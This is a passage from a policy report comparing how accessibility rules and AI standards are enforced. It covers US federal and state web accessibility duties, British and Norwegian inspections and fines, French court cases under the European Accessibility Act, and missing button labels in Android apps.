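Rules can offer certainty without demanding perfection. Under Europe's presumption of conformity, businesses that meet a recognised standard are presumed to comply with the law, but they can also comply in other ways. The Title II rule excuses faults that have only a minimal effect on a disabled person's use of a site. The current WCAG 3 draft groups requirements by how much harm a failure can do, from physical danger to "friction", so a site owner could report having fixed the most serious faults before reaching full conformance.

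ITIF's point about old versions is partly right. Kuykendall expected the reference to WCAG to make Section 508 a "living document", but the rule names version 2.0, so W3C's later versions did not change what agencies had to do. The harm is limited because W3C designed the versions of WCAG 2 to build on each other, so a site that meets 2.2 also meets 2.0. Owners are free to do better than the law requires, but the law gives them no reason to. WCAG 3 will have a different structure, which will make the next change harder for legislators.

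### AI standards in late 2026

The AI Act uses the same legal device as EN 301 549. In June 2021, CEN and CENELEC set up a committee, JTC 21, to write the supporting standards, and the Commission formally requested them in 2023. Smith attributes the later delays to the complexity of the work, limited resources, the need for agreement in an unusually large committee, and requirements that no international standard had covered. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together.

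In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They aimed to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the move suspended the usual search for consensus and that many of the specialists involved strongly opposed it.

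The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. In July the EU also postponed the duties that the standard supports, which apply to high-risk AI systems.

| Standard | Who writes it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | CEN and CENELEC | Quality management at providers of high-risk AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies ISO and IEC | Management of AI at any organisation that builds or uses it |
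| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, an American government agency | Voluntary steps for managing AI risks |
| Content Credentials | C2PA, an industry coalition | A signed record of where a file came from |

Campaigners have criticised the membership of JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that technology companies are writing the rules for their own products. Of the 143 members the group counted, 55% represented companies (54) or consultancies (24) and 9% represented civil society, according to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025). In its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

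The two counts may differ because a self-employed consultant could be counted as an "independent" in one and as an industry representative in the other. Outsiders can't check, since the committee's platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The Commission argues that the work needs industry's technical knowledge. It also points out that a small-business association leads the working group responsible for EN 18286 and that consumer and trade union bodies take part. After a fourteen-month inquiry, the Ombudsman found no maladministration but asked the Commission to seek more openness from the standards bodies (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

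WCAG's drafts, by contrast, are public, and the first page lists its editors' employers. A small business can also read the finished text for free. European standards bodies normally sell theirs, although the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to standards that have become part of EU law.

EN 18286 also offers less to an ordinary deployer than WCAG offers to a website owner. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for organizations that provide AI systems, so a company that only uses a vendor's hiring software is outside its main audience. The standard covers how a provider runs its business, including its documentation and its control of a system over the system's life. Customers can't see whether a provider follows its own procedures, whereas they can measure the contrast of a web page.

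ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) covers organisations that only use AI. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic have both announced certificates, but they are large developers, so this is little evidence of adoption among small deployers. A certificate shows that an auditor approved a firm's management system, not that its chatbot has working safeguards. The Commission also decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not support the AI Act's quality-management duty, because the standard and the Act have different aims and different concepts of risk. A European provider that adopted the standard early may therefore have to do more work to meet that duty.

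The NIST framework, also from 2023, is a guide for organisations to govern, map, measure and manage their AI risks. It has no pass mark or certificate, so nobody can reliably count the firms that follow it. Legislators have still begun to refer to it. A 2025 Texas law offers a defence to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's guidance on generative AI, or with another recognised framework. Referring to the latest version avoids tying the defence to an old text, but companies can't know in advance what they will have to do to comply with the next one.

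Content Credentials come closest to WCAG in that anyone with the right software can check a file for them. They can record which tool made an image and how it was edited. But many programs and websites discard the record when they save or upload a file, so a missing record doesn't show that the original tool left it out. A 2025 California law will require large online platforms to look for such records from January 2027. The law refers to "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body but doesn't name C2PA or a version, so each platform must work out which specifications count.

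## United States public bodies: duties with little enforcement

Government home pages have far fewer detected errors than the web as a whole, and public bodies have duties that shops don't. Federal agencies have had to follow a technical standard for about 25 years. State and local governments were due to start following one in April 2026, but the Justice Department postponed the deadline four days before it arrived. Nobody regularly inspects either group's websites. In the EU, national monitoring bodies regularly inspect public-sector sites.

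### What Section 508 requires

Congress gave Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act its present form in 1998. It requires federal agencies to make their technology usable by disabled employees and disabled members of the public. It does not cover states, cities or private companies.

Much of the enforcement was supposed to come through purchasing, since vendors would have a strong reason to fix their products if agencies refused inaccessible ones. But agencies ask for accessibility more often than they check for it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, surveyed 60 agencies for its *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*. It found that 48% almost always put accessibility requirements in their requests for bids, but only 30% almost always verify that the delivered product meets them. Agencies say vendors' own conformance reports are often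 unreliable, so an unchecked product may well have faults.

Eight agencies reported 979 exceptions for buying the closest match when nothing fully conformed. About half of all agencies do not track these exceptions. GSA found no meaningful link between how well an agency handled purchasing and how much of its tested technology conformed.

An agency that breaks the law does not face a fine. A disabled person can sue or complain to the agency itself, which handles the complaint under its procedures for disability discrimination. In one year, 15 of the 60 agencies received 136 complaints, 81 of them at one agency, and resolved 125. Federal websites get more than two billion visits a month, so very few visitors complain. Some may not know how to. *Improving Accessibility of Federal Government Websites* (Johnson and Castro, 2021) found that a third of popular federal sites had no easy-to-find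 page with contact details for reporting a barrier.

The law requires the Justice Department to report on agencies' compliance every two years, but when Johnson and Castro wrote, the department had not made a report public since 2012. Public reports might have made up for the lack of penalties. Congress has since required GSA to assess agencies annually and publish the data.

### Government sites when the law was new

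*Accessibility of Internet Websites through Time* (Hackett, Parmanto and Zeng, 2004) compared government websites with popular ones from 1997 to 2002, the years when Section 508 took its present form. The study used old copies of the sites from the Internet Archive. It randomly sampled 40 sites for each year from a list of 500 popular ones and followed 22 government sites throughout.

Their software checked each site against 25 items from WCAG 1.0 and compared the number of faults with the number of places where a fault could have occurred. For example, a page with ten images, four of which lacked a description, had four faults out of a possible ten. The software combined the results into a barrier score, giving more weight to the more serious items. A score of zero meant the software found no barriers, and the researchers treated 5.5 as the limit for an accessible site.

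The popular sites got worse from year to year and had passed the limit by 2001, while the government sites stayed close to it throughout. Both groups became more complex, but complexity was much more closely associated with barriers on popular sites (a correlation of 0.46) than on government sites (0.14). Squaring these correlations shows that complexity can account for about 21% of the variation in barriers on popular sites and 2% on government sites. The journal version, *A retrospective look at website accessibility over time* (2005), credits government sites with limiting their use of scripts, the small programs that run inside a page.

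This fits the idea that the law protected government sites from the general decline, but their scores had already been stable for several years when the Access Board issued its web rules in 2000. Agencies may have been preparing for the rules, or they may have built plainer websites. The 22 government sites were also a small convenience sample. A companion study, *A longitudinal evaluation of accessibility* (Hackett and Parmanto, 2005), found that university websites became less accessible over the same years. Universities had general duties not to discriminate against disabled people, but Section 508 did not apply to them.

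### The fiscal 2025 assessment

GSA's latest assessment gives federal agencies an average conformance score of 1.96 out of 5, and agencies' scores ranged from 0 to 4.94. Each agency reported on its ten most viewed public pages, and 37% of those pages fully conformed. Twelve of the 60 agencies had not tested their ten pages. About half of agencies said they did not routinely test their technology.

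| Type of technology | Share tested in the past year | Share of those tested that fully conformed | Share of the most viewed that fully conformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | 37% | 72% | 37% |
| Internal web pages | 53% | 65% | 41% |
| Public documents | 25% | 38% | 37% |
| Software | 5% | 47% | – |
| Hardware | 4% | 83% | – |
| Public videos | – | – | 45% |

The 72% for public web pages is much higher than the 37%, but it covers only pages that agencies chose to test. GSA found that agencies testing a narrow selection tend to report higher conformance. Multiplying the first two columns shows that agencies had confirmed full conformance for about 27% of their public pages and less than 10% of their public documents.

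The 37% figure may slightly understate conformance at the agencies that did test. GSA's notes suggest that it counted untested pages as failures. If so, about 46% of the most viewed pages conformed at the 48 agencies that tested them.

The figures for the most viewed pages are higher than in earlier years, but GSA warns readers not to compare them. It had reduced the number of questions, and each large department submitted a single list of ten pages, whereas its subdivisions used to report separately. Fewer agencies said they lacked the resources to test, which removed some zeros from the average, and 43 agencies did not respond. The percentage could therefore have risen even if no agency had repaired a page. The answers are also all self-reported, and GSA has asked Congress to direct agencies to have their most used public services independently checked.

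### What the better agencies do

The Social Security Administration was the only large agency rated "Very High" in all five of GSA's categories, according to FedScoop's *Government tech largely falls short on accessibility requirements, GSA finds*. Two small bodies, the National Mediation Board and the Access Board, received the same ratings. The Justice Department, which is supposed to report on other agencies' compliance, was rated "Low" or "Very Low" in every category, as were the departments of Labor, Veterans Affairs, and Housing and Urban Development.

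Size does not explain the difference, since large and small agencies appear at both ends of the scale. Procedures seem to matter more. GSA scored each agency on how well it had built accessibility into its policies, purchasing and testing. Of the 36 agencies in the upper half on this measure, 16 were also in the upper half for conformance, compared with only 3 of the other 24.

The relationship between procedures and conformance is partly built into the scoring, because an agency that couldn't afford to test received a zero for conformance and a lower score for procedures. Still, 20 agencies had relatively good procedures but poor results, so a written policy is not enough to ensure conformance.

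Deadlines for repairs look more promising. About 70% of agencies set none, but 80% to 90% of those with deadlines said they often or almost always met them. This suggests that agencies can fix many faults when they have a deadline. However, agencies that set deadlines may already have been more committed to accessibility.

Only 17 of the 60 agencies have a full-time manager for Section 508, and 35 have a part-time one who spends an average of nine hours a week on it. Between 12% and 17% of agencies ask disabled people to try technology before release, depending on the type of technology.

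### Good home pages, poor conformance

The low error counts on .gov home pages are compatible with a conformance score of 1.96 because the two measure different things. WebAIM counts faults on home pages, whereas GSA checks whether each item conforms fully. GSA also covers documents, software and equipment that the public may never see.

Johnson and Castro's independent scan in 2021 shows how much more accessible an agency's home page can be than the rest of its technology. They scored pages out of 100, deducting a point for each detected fault, and treated 90 as a pass. Of 72 federal home pages, 70% passed, but only 52% of the sites they could check also passed on their second and third most popular pages. The Federal Aviation Administration's home page scored 100, while its map of airport delays scored 51. The home pages of Justice, Labor and Veterans Affairs all scored at least 97, yet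 GSA's assessment four years later put these three departments among the worst. Their technology might have deteriorated since 2021, but they also likely took better care of their home pages than of everything else.

Section 508 does not fully explain the good home pages. Many .gov addresses belong to states, counties and cities, which it does not cover. Government sites also carry little advertising and have no product photos. Still, the federal record is better than the commercial web's, and the duty probably contributed, if only by giving agencies a standard, some staff and a reason to write accessibility into contracts. But most agencies still do not test routinely or verify what they buy, and those are the tasks outsiders are least able to see.

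### The rule for state and local government

Title II of the ADA has prohibited disability discrimination by state and local governments since 1990, but for decades it had no technical standard for websites. The Justice Department invited comments on one in 2010 and again in 2016, dropped the project in 2017, and revived it in 2023. In April 2024 it issued a rule requiring websites and apps to meet WCAG 2.1. The rule also covers systems that a government obtains under contract, so a county is responsible for the accessibility of the payment software it licenses.

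Governments serving at least 50,000 people had until 24 April 2026 to comply, and smaller ones had another year. In September 2025 the department said it might propose making parts of the rule "less costly", as Launey and Vu reported. In February 2026 it instead sent the White House an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented. Disability advocates requested meetings with the reviewing office and held many, but LFLegal reports that the office cancelled the rest on 7 April. On 20 April the department moved the deadlines to 26 April 2027 for larger governments and 26 April 2028 for smaller ones.

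In *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), the Department of Justice said it was extending the dates mainly because it had overestimated governments' staffing and the available technology. It had expected more from automation, and it found that generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible material at scale. It relied on its own observations and on letters from universities, schools and the Small Business Administration's advocacy office. The only survey it described covered 60 members of one schools association.

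The department also argued that W3C's standard leaves governments unsure what the law requires because it links to explanatory pages that can change at any time. This argument is weak because, as the department acknowledges, the rule adopts the text that W3C published in June 2018. If W3C rewrites its advice on meeting the 4.5 to 1 contrast ratio, for example, the required ratio stays the same.

Lawsuits were a more serious concern because Title II carries a private right of action. Once the deadline passed, disabled residents could have sued governments that missed the standard and recovered their lawyers' fees. The department noted that it could not prevent these suits by declining to enforce the rule. An administration can relieve federal agencies of Section 508 by not enforcing it, but it had to change the deadline to relieve governments of the Title II rule. A private right of action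 therefore makes a mandate harder to ignore, and it may also give the organisations covered more reason to lobby against the mandate.

The department estimated that the delay would save governments $2.8 billion over ten years in present value. About $1 billion of this comes from paying the initial cost a year later, and $1.7 billion comes from having one year less of upkeep within the ten-year period. That also means a year less of accessible services, a loss the department said it could not quantify. In its 2024 analysis, which used the same longer timetable, the department had estimated the rule's benefits at about $4.5 billion a year and its costs at $3.2 billion.

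### Objections and what has happened since

Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, said in *Justice Department Delays Web Accessibility Requirements; Federation Calls for Immediate Reversal* that blind people had already waited 16 years since the first proposal and 36 since the ADA. The Federation was especially worried about blind students, who fall behind when they can't read course materials or submit assignments. It had also told the Justice Department that the rule already excuses governments from changes that would impose an undue burden. The department replied that governments would have to spend time documenting that defence and might still have to argue it in court.

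Accessibility organisations in higher education objected that a delay would penalise universities that had prepared on time. The department denied this, since those universities keep everything they had built. But a university that spent money to meet a deadline that was then postponed has less reason to take the next one seriously.

The Department of Health and Human Services has a parallel rule for organisations that receive its funding. It postponed the rule's first deadline by a year, to 11 May 2027, and published the change on the day the rule was due to apply, according to the University of Oregon's *2027 Federal Web Accessibility Regulations*. The university, which both rules cover, says the delays do not affect its commitment to accessible web content, but we can't infer from its statement how many other universities reduced their efforts.

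The Federation sued both departments on 21 May. According to Jenkins and Vu (2026), it claims that the departments unlawfully skipped the usual public comment period and that their decisions were arbitrary. Others wanted the government to go further. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy recommends that DOJ withdraw ADA accessibility rule for small governments* (2026) argues that the Justice Department had no authority to adopt the rule. Counties had asked for more time and an exemption for the smallest counties. NACo's *DOJ rule grants extension on ADA web-based accessibility requirements* (2026) reported in June that the department still planned to propose cheaper requirements.

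The new dates still stood in November 2026, when McCall (2026), in *Government customers will make accessibility your problem*, advised software vendors to prepare for April 2027. Sims (2026), in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*, urged governments to focus on what they buy. Federal agencies have done this for years, at least when writing requests for bids, but half of them still check deliveries for accessibility only sometimes, rarely or never.

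## Europe: monitoring, deadlines and fines

European governments test public websites, while American governments mostly leave testing to each site's owner. In several European countries, inspectors tell the owner what is wrong, set a deadline and then test the site again. The results show how many owners fix faults after an inspector reports them, which the record of American lawsuits does not show.

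### The Web Accessibility Directive

The EU's Web Accessibility Directive of 2016 requires public bodies to make their websites and apps accessible. The standard EN 301 549 provides the technical requirements. Each body must publish an accessibility statement that lists known faults and gives users a way to report others. Member states must test a sample of sites and send the results to the European Commission. The directive sets a minimum and puts no duties on private companies, as Stortinget, Norway's parliament, noted when it considered the rules.

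The sample size depends on population. In each of the first two monitoring periods, a country had to run simplified tests, which rely mainly on software, on 75 websites plus two for every 100,000 inhabitants. The rate then rose to three per 100,000. It also had to test ten websites in depth, plus one for every twenty in the simplified sample. For Norway's 5.6 million people, this meant 186 simplified and 19 in-depth tests at first, and 242 and 22 later, according to *Norway’s Monitoring Report for the EU Web Accessibility Directive (WAD) 2024* by Uu-tilsynet, the country's accessibility regulator. A country of 80 million would have started with 1,675 simplified tests and about 94 in-depth ones.

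Governments can also fall behind on this duty. Norway, which is outside the EU but adopts much of its law, has applied the directive since February 2023. Open Government Partnership's *Enforce Regulations for Universal Design of ICT* records a plan to run about 280 simplified and 30 to 35 in-depth checks of public bodies from 2024, if resources allowed. By the end of 2024, Norway had run no in-depth checks, and its only simplified checks were a pilot covering 255 websites.

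Those 255 sites scored an average of 91 out of 100. The score is the average, across automated tests, of the share of page elements that pass, so a site can score well despite many faults. One local government site scored 97.7 although the software found 17,691 faulty elements on its 652 pages, about 27 per page. Public bodies reported lower compliance, 82%, in their accessibility statements, probably because the statements also cover requirements that software can't test.

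The National Disability Authority's *Summary of Ireland’s Monitoring 2022-2024* reports that sites reviewed in depth in more than one year, such as those of the health service and the central government, had significantly improved. These are among the most prominent sites in the country, and their owners can probably afford repairs that a small council can't.

### What happens after a British inspection

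The United Kingdom wrote the directive into its own law through the *Public Sector Bodies (Websites and Mobile Applications) (No. 2) Accessibility Regulations 2018* (2018) and kept the rules after leaving the EU. They require a minister to monitor public bodies and publish the results every three years. The latest results, in the Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024), cover 1,203 websites and 21 apps that the service tested between January 2022 and September 2024.

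The service compiled lists of public bodies and put them in random order for simplified tests. It also randomly selected some larger organisations for detailed tests. Schools, nurseries and public broadcasters are exempt. The service added a few sites because of complaints, but it received only 12 complaints in nearly three years, so testing only in response to complaints would have covered almost no sites.

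In a simplified test, an inspector runs Deque's scanner on a small sample of pages, then checks by hand for common faults that scanners miss. For example, the inspector navigates each page using only a keyboard and enlarges it to four times its normal size. A detailed test covers more pages and all 55 WCAG requirements then in scope. The service sends its findings to the owner, who normally has 12 weeks to make repairs, and then rechecks the listed faults.

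| Test | Sites or apps tested | No faults at first test | Faults found | Faults fixed | Completed cases with no further action recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 1,151 | 10 | 26,171 | 53% | 70% |
| Detailed | 52 | 0 | 2,736 | 68% | 50% |
| App | 21 | 0 | 880 | 84% | 60% |

Several years after the legal duty took effect, fewer than 1% of sites passed even the simplified test, so the duty alone had not produced conforming websites. Low contrast affected 77% of the sites, about the same share as in worldwide scans from that period, although the British inspectors checked several pages per site and the scans checked only one. On 76% of sites, keyboard users could not always see which link or button they had selected.

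After the inspectors wrote to them, owners fixed at least 53% of the faults found in simplified tests. Another third had no retest result because the owner had removed the page or never replied. Some of these faults may also belong to the 209 cases still open when the period ended. Among faults with a known outcome, owners fixed 79%. According to the report's summary, only 12.4% of all faults remained unfixed, but this figure is too low because it omits faults that remained after detailed and app tests.

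Repairs usually took more than one letter. At the 12-week check, only about a third of the sites were acceptable, meaning the owner had fixed the faults or had a short-term plan to fix any that remained. After further correspondence the share rose to 70%. The Central Digital and Data Office's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps 2020-2021* reports 59% for the previous period. The Government Digital Service attributes part of the increase from 59% to its inspectors spending more time writing to owners. The 70% overstates how many sites had fixed every fault, because it includes sites that still had only a plan to fix some of them.

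The service had no comparison group of sites that it tested without telling the owners, and some faults would have disappeared anyway when owners redesigned pages. But 12 weeks is a short time, and the retest covers exactly the faults the inspector listed, so the inspections probably caused most of the repairs.

It is less clear whether the improvement lasts. The service retested some of its 2020 and 2021 sites and could compare 47 of them. Average faults per page fell from 3.3 to 2.0, though changes in the testing method may explain part of the fall. Only three sites had no faults. The number of organisations with a satisfactory outcome stayed at 23, because six that had satisfied the inspectors the first time did not do so the second time, while six others satisfied them only the second time. The service observes that organisations often lose knowledge of accessibility when staff leave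 or change roles.

Organisations that ignore the inspectors risk little at first. About 6% of those in simplified tests never replied. The inspectors pass every case to an equality body and recommend whether it should consider enforcement. In England, Scotland and Wales this is the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which can open an investigation or seek a binding agreement. The Commission sent first letters to 93 organisations in England and Wales. Of these, 66 complied without formal enforcement, and the other cases were still open. In Northern Ireland, enforcement depends on a disabled user bringing a case in a county court, normally within six months.

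Most public bodies made repairs without being fined. One reason may be that many had not known what was wrong. Of the 276 organisations that answered the service's survey, 53% named awareness of the regulations as a barrier and 53% named funding. An inspector's report helps with awareness but not with funding. The survey was voluntary, so it probably overrepresents organisations that took the inspection seriously.

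Some faults also lay outside the owner's control. Owners can claim an exemption where repairs would be a disproportionate burden, and they did so for 17% of sites in simplified tests, 37% of sites in detailed tests and 57% of apps. Outside suppliers often build the services that the detailed tests examine. A council whose payment system has unlabelled buttons may have to renegotiate a contract before anyone can fix them. Similarly, a business using a vendor's chatbot may depend on the vendor to add a missing safeguard.

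### Norway's daily fines

Norway has applied accessibility rules to private companies as well as public bodies since July 2014. The rules at first covered only new or substantially upgraded websites, but since January 2021 they have covered all websites. Norwegian online shops have therefore had to meet a named standard for much longer than most in the EU.

Uu-tilsynet's *How we do inspections on websites* (2021) describes the regulator's procedure. The regulator gives at least 14 days' notice, tests a sample of pages and tasks, and sends a preliminary report with screenshots of the errors. The organisation has two weeks to dispute the findings. The final report comes with an order to correct the breaches within eight weeks, after which the regulator tests again. If errors remain, it sets a new deadline, usually 14 days, and a fine for every day after that until the organisation has fixed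 them. The fine must be large enough that leaving the errors isn't profitable. The regulator also publishes its inspection reports.

Publicity can add to the pressure. In November 2017 the regulator judged the airline SAS's redesigned website "impossible to use" and threatened a fine. All the Norwegian newspapers covered it, according to G3ict's *How making inaccessible websites illegal in Norway changed the conversation*. SAS could hardly argue that an accessible airline website was impractical, because its competitor Norwegian had received only minor criticisms in an inspection a year earlier.

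A more recent case involved HelsaMi, a portal where about 425,000 people in central Norway can see their medical records. UsableNet's *Norway's HelsaMi Case* (2025) reports that inspectors found 119 errors. The operator fixed almost half of them in response to an order, but 64 remained at the deadline. The regulator then gave the operator until 19 December 2025 to fix the rest or pay 50,000 kroner (roughly €4,300) a day.

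The regulator has used the same threat for smaller failings and against suppliers. It warned at least five public bodies that they would owe 5,000 kroner a day for not publishing an accessibility statement, according to LFLegal. Inside Telecom's *Dagbøter for mangel på universell utforming* describes deadlines for municipalities and IT suppliers whose products, including teaching materials, had faults. The regulator's director said that most of the faults were not especially costly or technically difficult to correct. Ordering a supplier, rather than a single municipality, to fix a product can help every municipality that uses it.

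The best evidence on Norwegian websites in general is from 2018, four years after the rules took effect. Uu-tilsynet's *Digital barriers on Norwegian websites 2018* (2019) describes 26,818 tests, mostly manual, on 278 websites of large organisations. The tests covered 16 of the 35 WCAG requirements in Norwegian law.

| Group, 2018 | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| All 278 websites | 60% |
| Public sector | 65% |
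| Private sector | 57% |
| Online shops | 52% |
| News and other media | 53% |
| Websites bought or built since July 2014 | 62% |
| Older websites | 57% |

The best website passed 92% of the tests and the worst 34%. The five-point gap between newer and older websites is the survey's closest measure of the law's effect, since most of the older sites were not yet covered by the rules. The gap may overstate that effect, because newer sites also benefit from newer site-building tools. The regulator thinks websites had improved since its first survey in 2014, but the two surveys used different methods.

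Norwegian law treated public and private websites almost alike at the time, so the existence of a duty can't explain why public sites did better. The regulator points to an earlier survey in which public bodies were more familiar with the rules. Online shops and newspapers also change their pages constantly. Both explanations could apply to American government sites too.

Fines were unlikely to worry a typical company in those years, because inspections were rare. The regulator had previously inspected 14 of the 278 organisations surveyed, or 5%, according to the full survey report, Difi's *Digitale barrierar på norske nettstader 2018* (2019). Most of the 14 were large organisations with many users, which the regulator's policy is to prioritise, so the share among small firms was presumably even lower. In a 2024 survey, most organisations knew that Norway had accessibility rules, but only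 a minority knew the specific requirements for their websites (Uu-tilsynet, 2024).

Major Norwegian services now do well in automated tests. Inal, Shalawadi and Papachristos (2026), in *Legally Mandated, but Still Inaccessible*, ran Google's Lighthouse on banks, newspapers, shops, health services and public agencies. The average score was 97.9 for the kinds of service older people use most, 97.4 for those they use moderately and 92.7 for those they use least. The worldwide median in 2025 was just over 85. The law may have raised the Norwegian scores, but large banks and national newspapers would probably beat the median in any rich country.

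The same study surveyed 294 people aged 55 to 90 about what kept them from using such services more. Lack of support came first, at 29%, followed by worries about privacy or security (28%), fear of making mistakes (27%) and complexity (26%). Only 11% mentioned small print or other visual problems. People described unfamiliar jargon, failed logins and menus that moved just after they had learned where everything was. One respondent felt led into "labyrinths that I don't understand".

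Inal and colleagues conclude that meeting WCAG's AA level is necessary but not sufficient. Their data support a narrower conclusion, because a high Lighthouse score doesn't establish that a site meets the standard. Some of the respondents' complaints, such as text that runs off the page when enlarged, may be breaches that the scan missed. Others, such as frequent redesigns, are about things that the AA level hardly covers, and fines for breaching the standard wouldn't change them. The researchers recruited respondents online through associations and social media, and about 70% had a university degree, so the survey probably missed the people who struggle most.

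### The European Accessibility Act

The European Accessibility Act, a directive the EU adopted in 2019, has extended accessibility duties to many private businesses since 28 June 2025. It covers products such as computers, smartphones and cash machines, and services such as consumer banking, e-books, passenger transport and online shopping. *Digital accessibility*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that shops must now make both their websites and their apps accessible. Service businesses with fewer than ten employees and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets are exempt. Larger ones can claim that a requirement would be a disproportionate burden or would fundamentally alter the service.

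Each country chooses its own regulator and penalties, and the early approaches differ. Sweden's regulator began targeted reviews of online shops in October 2025, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Italy introduced a two-stage procedure in May 2026. The regulator first agrees repairs and deadlines with the business, then can start sanctions proceedings if faults remain. Denmark's regulator, as noted earlier, preferred dialogue while it waited for the supporting standards.

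In France, disability associations went to court themselves. On 7 July 2025, nine days after the Act began to apply, apiDV and Droit Pluriel sent formal notices to the supermarket chains Auchan, Carrefour and E.Leclerc and the frozen-food retailer Picard. A court in Lille ruled in Auchan's favour on 5 May 2026. Silktide, an accessibility software company, describes the decision as the first in the EU under a national law implementing the Act.

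The Lille court considered Auchan's website obviously inaccessible but refused an interim order, as BCLP's *Understanding French Website Accessibility Laws* (2026) explains. The difficulty was how France's 2005 accessibility law fits with the Act's requirements, which France added to its Consumer Code in 2023. The court read the French rules as exempting companies with a turnover below €250 million, according to Silktide (2026), even though the EU directive exempts only very small firms. The associations have appealed to a higher court in Douai. If the Lille reading survives, many medium-sized French shops would have no duty that a court could enforce.

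On 4 June 2026, a court in Caen found Carrefour's grocery website and app insufficiently accessible, relying on the company's own accessibility information. The court gave Carrefour six months to comply. If it misses that deadline, it must pay €500 a day until it complies, according to GetWCAG's *French Court Orders Carrefour to Make Website Accessible*. When Silktide described the two rulings, E.Leclerc's hearing was scheduled for 22 September 2026 and Picard had no confirmed date. Both companies are well above the €250 million threshold.

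The Carrefour penalty is small. At €500 a day, a full year of refusal would cost €182,500, less than 0.1% of turnover even for a company just above the threshold. The regional health service that operates the Norwegian patient portal faced more than eight times as much per day. Repairs might cost a retailer of Carrefour's size more than €182,500, so compliance depends on whether the company wants to obey the court and protect its reputation, or whether the court is willing to raise the penalty.

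Private companies in Europe can face larger fines, though not all of these come from the Act. Iniesta reports in *Vueling Airlines fined for not having an accessible website* that Spain's National High Court upheld a €90,000 fine on the airline for its inaccessible website, along with a six-month ban on competing for certain public aid. That case arose under older Spanish rules.

It is too early to say whether the Act has improved private websites. The worldwide scan of early 2026 found slightly more home pages with errors than a year before, but it mixes European shops with millions of pages that the Act doesn't cover. A useful study would compare European shops with similar American ones, or covered businesses with those just small enough to be exempt. It would also have to start well before June 2025, because companies had six years' notice, and if some prepared early, comparing 2024 with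 2026 would understate the effect. In Norway, private sites still failed more than two in five tests four years after the country's rules took effect, which is some reason to expect only modest improvement.

### Who inspects, who is told and what refusal costs

The regimes differ on three points that affect whether an owner makes repairs.

| Regime | Who inspects | How the owner hears of faults | What refusal costs |
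|---|---|---|---|
| American federal agencies | Mostly the agencies themselves | From their own tests, if they run any | No fine |
| American businesses | Disabled customers and their lawyers | Demand letter or lawsuit | Legal fees and sometimes damages |
| British public bodies | Government Digital Service | Report, reminders and a retest | Possible investigation or binding agreement |
| Norwegian businesses and public bodies | Uu-tilsynet | Published report, order and retest | Daily fine until repaired |
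| French retailers under the Act | Disability associations, in the first cases | Formal notice, then court | €500 a day in Carrefour's case |

The British results suggest that sending owners a specific list of faults and checking again later can work well even when the penalty is weak. Nearly all of these owners were in breach of their duty until an inspector wrote to them, and most then made repairs within months. This counts against the view that organisations neglect accessibility only because they don't want to pay for it. But public bodies may be unusually willing to cooperate, since they have no shareholders and answer to other parts of government. Private businesses may be less likely to act on the same letter if the penalty for ignoring it is weak.

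American defendants also learn what is wrong with their websites, and many pay far more than a British council that ignores its inspectors. But nobody has to test the site again unless the settlement requires it. Norway uses both retests and serious fines, but it has inspected few of the businesses it regulates, so most Norwegian companies have never received a list of faults.

Comparing countries can't separate the effect of the letter from the effect of the penalty, because each country uses a different combination of the two and applies it to different organisations. A regulator could separate them with a trial. British inspectors already choose sites from randomised lists, so they could delay the report for half of the sites, retest both halves after 12 weeks, and see how many faults the owners had fixed without being told about them.

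## Features that platforms supply and downstream makers leave unused

A British council with unlabelled buttons in its payment system may have to wait for a supplier to fix them, but app makers rarely depend on a supplier in this way. Apple and Google have already built a screen reader into the phone, and the app maker only has to supply the words for it to read. Of all the cases in accessibility, this one is most like a business using an AI model whose developer has already built the safeguards.

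### How an app's button gets its name

An Android app keeps a structured list of everything on the screen, including each button, picture and piece of text. TalkBack, Android's screen reader, goes through this list and announces each item. If a button contains text, TalkBack reads it. If the button contains only a picture, TalkBack has no text to read unless the developer fills in an attribute called the content description with a word or two, such as "Login". Without that description, TalkBack announces something like "Unlabeled, Button", as Fok, Zhong and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Large-Scale Longitudinal Analysis of Missing Label Accessibility Failures in Android Apps*.

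Google's support for developers had gaps. In *An Epidemiology-inspired Large-scale Analysis of Android App Accessibility* (2020), Ross, Zhang and colleagues looked at Lint, the checker that comes with Android's programming tools. Lint warned developers about most unlabelled image buttons, but not floating action buttons, and developers could publish an app without acting on the warnings. Some of the sample code in Android's general programming guides also lacked labels, so developers who copied it left them out too.

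### Android apps

Ross and colleagues tested 9,999 free apps and found that 53% of standard "Image Button" elements had no label. According to CREATE, the University of Washington's accessibility research centre, 23% of the apps in this research left more than 90% of their image buttons unlabelled, while another 23% labelled all of them. An earlier analysis of 5,753 apps by the same team found that 46% left more than 90% unlabelled, so the share depends heavily on which apps and buttons the researchers count.

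*Unblind Your Apps* (2020) examined 10,408 apps from Google's store and found at least one unlabelled image button in more than 77% of them. Popular apps did no better than obscure ones. Finance, business and transport apps had relatively complete labels, while games and photography apps had some of the worst.

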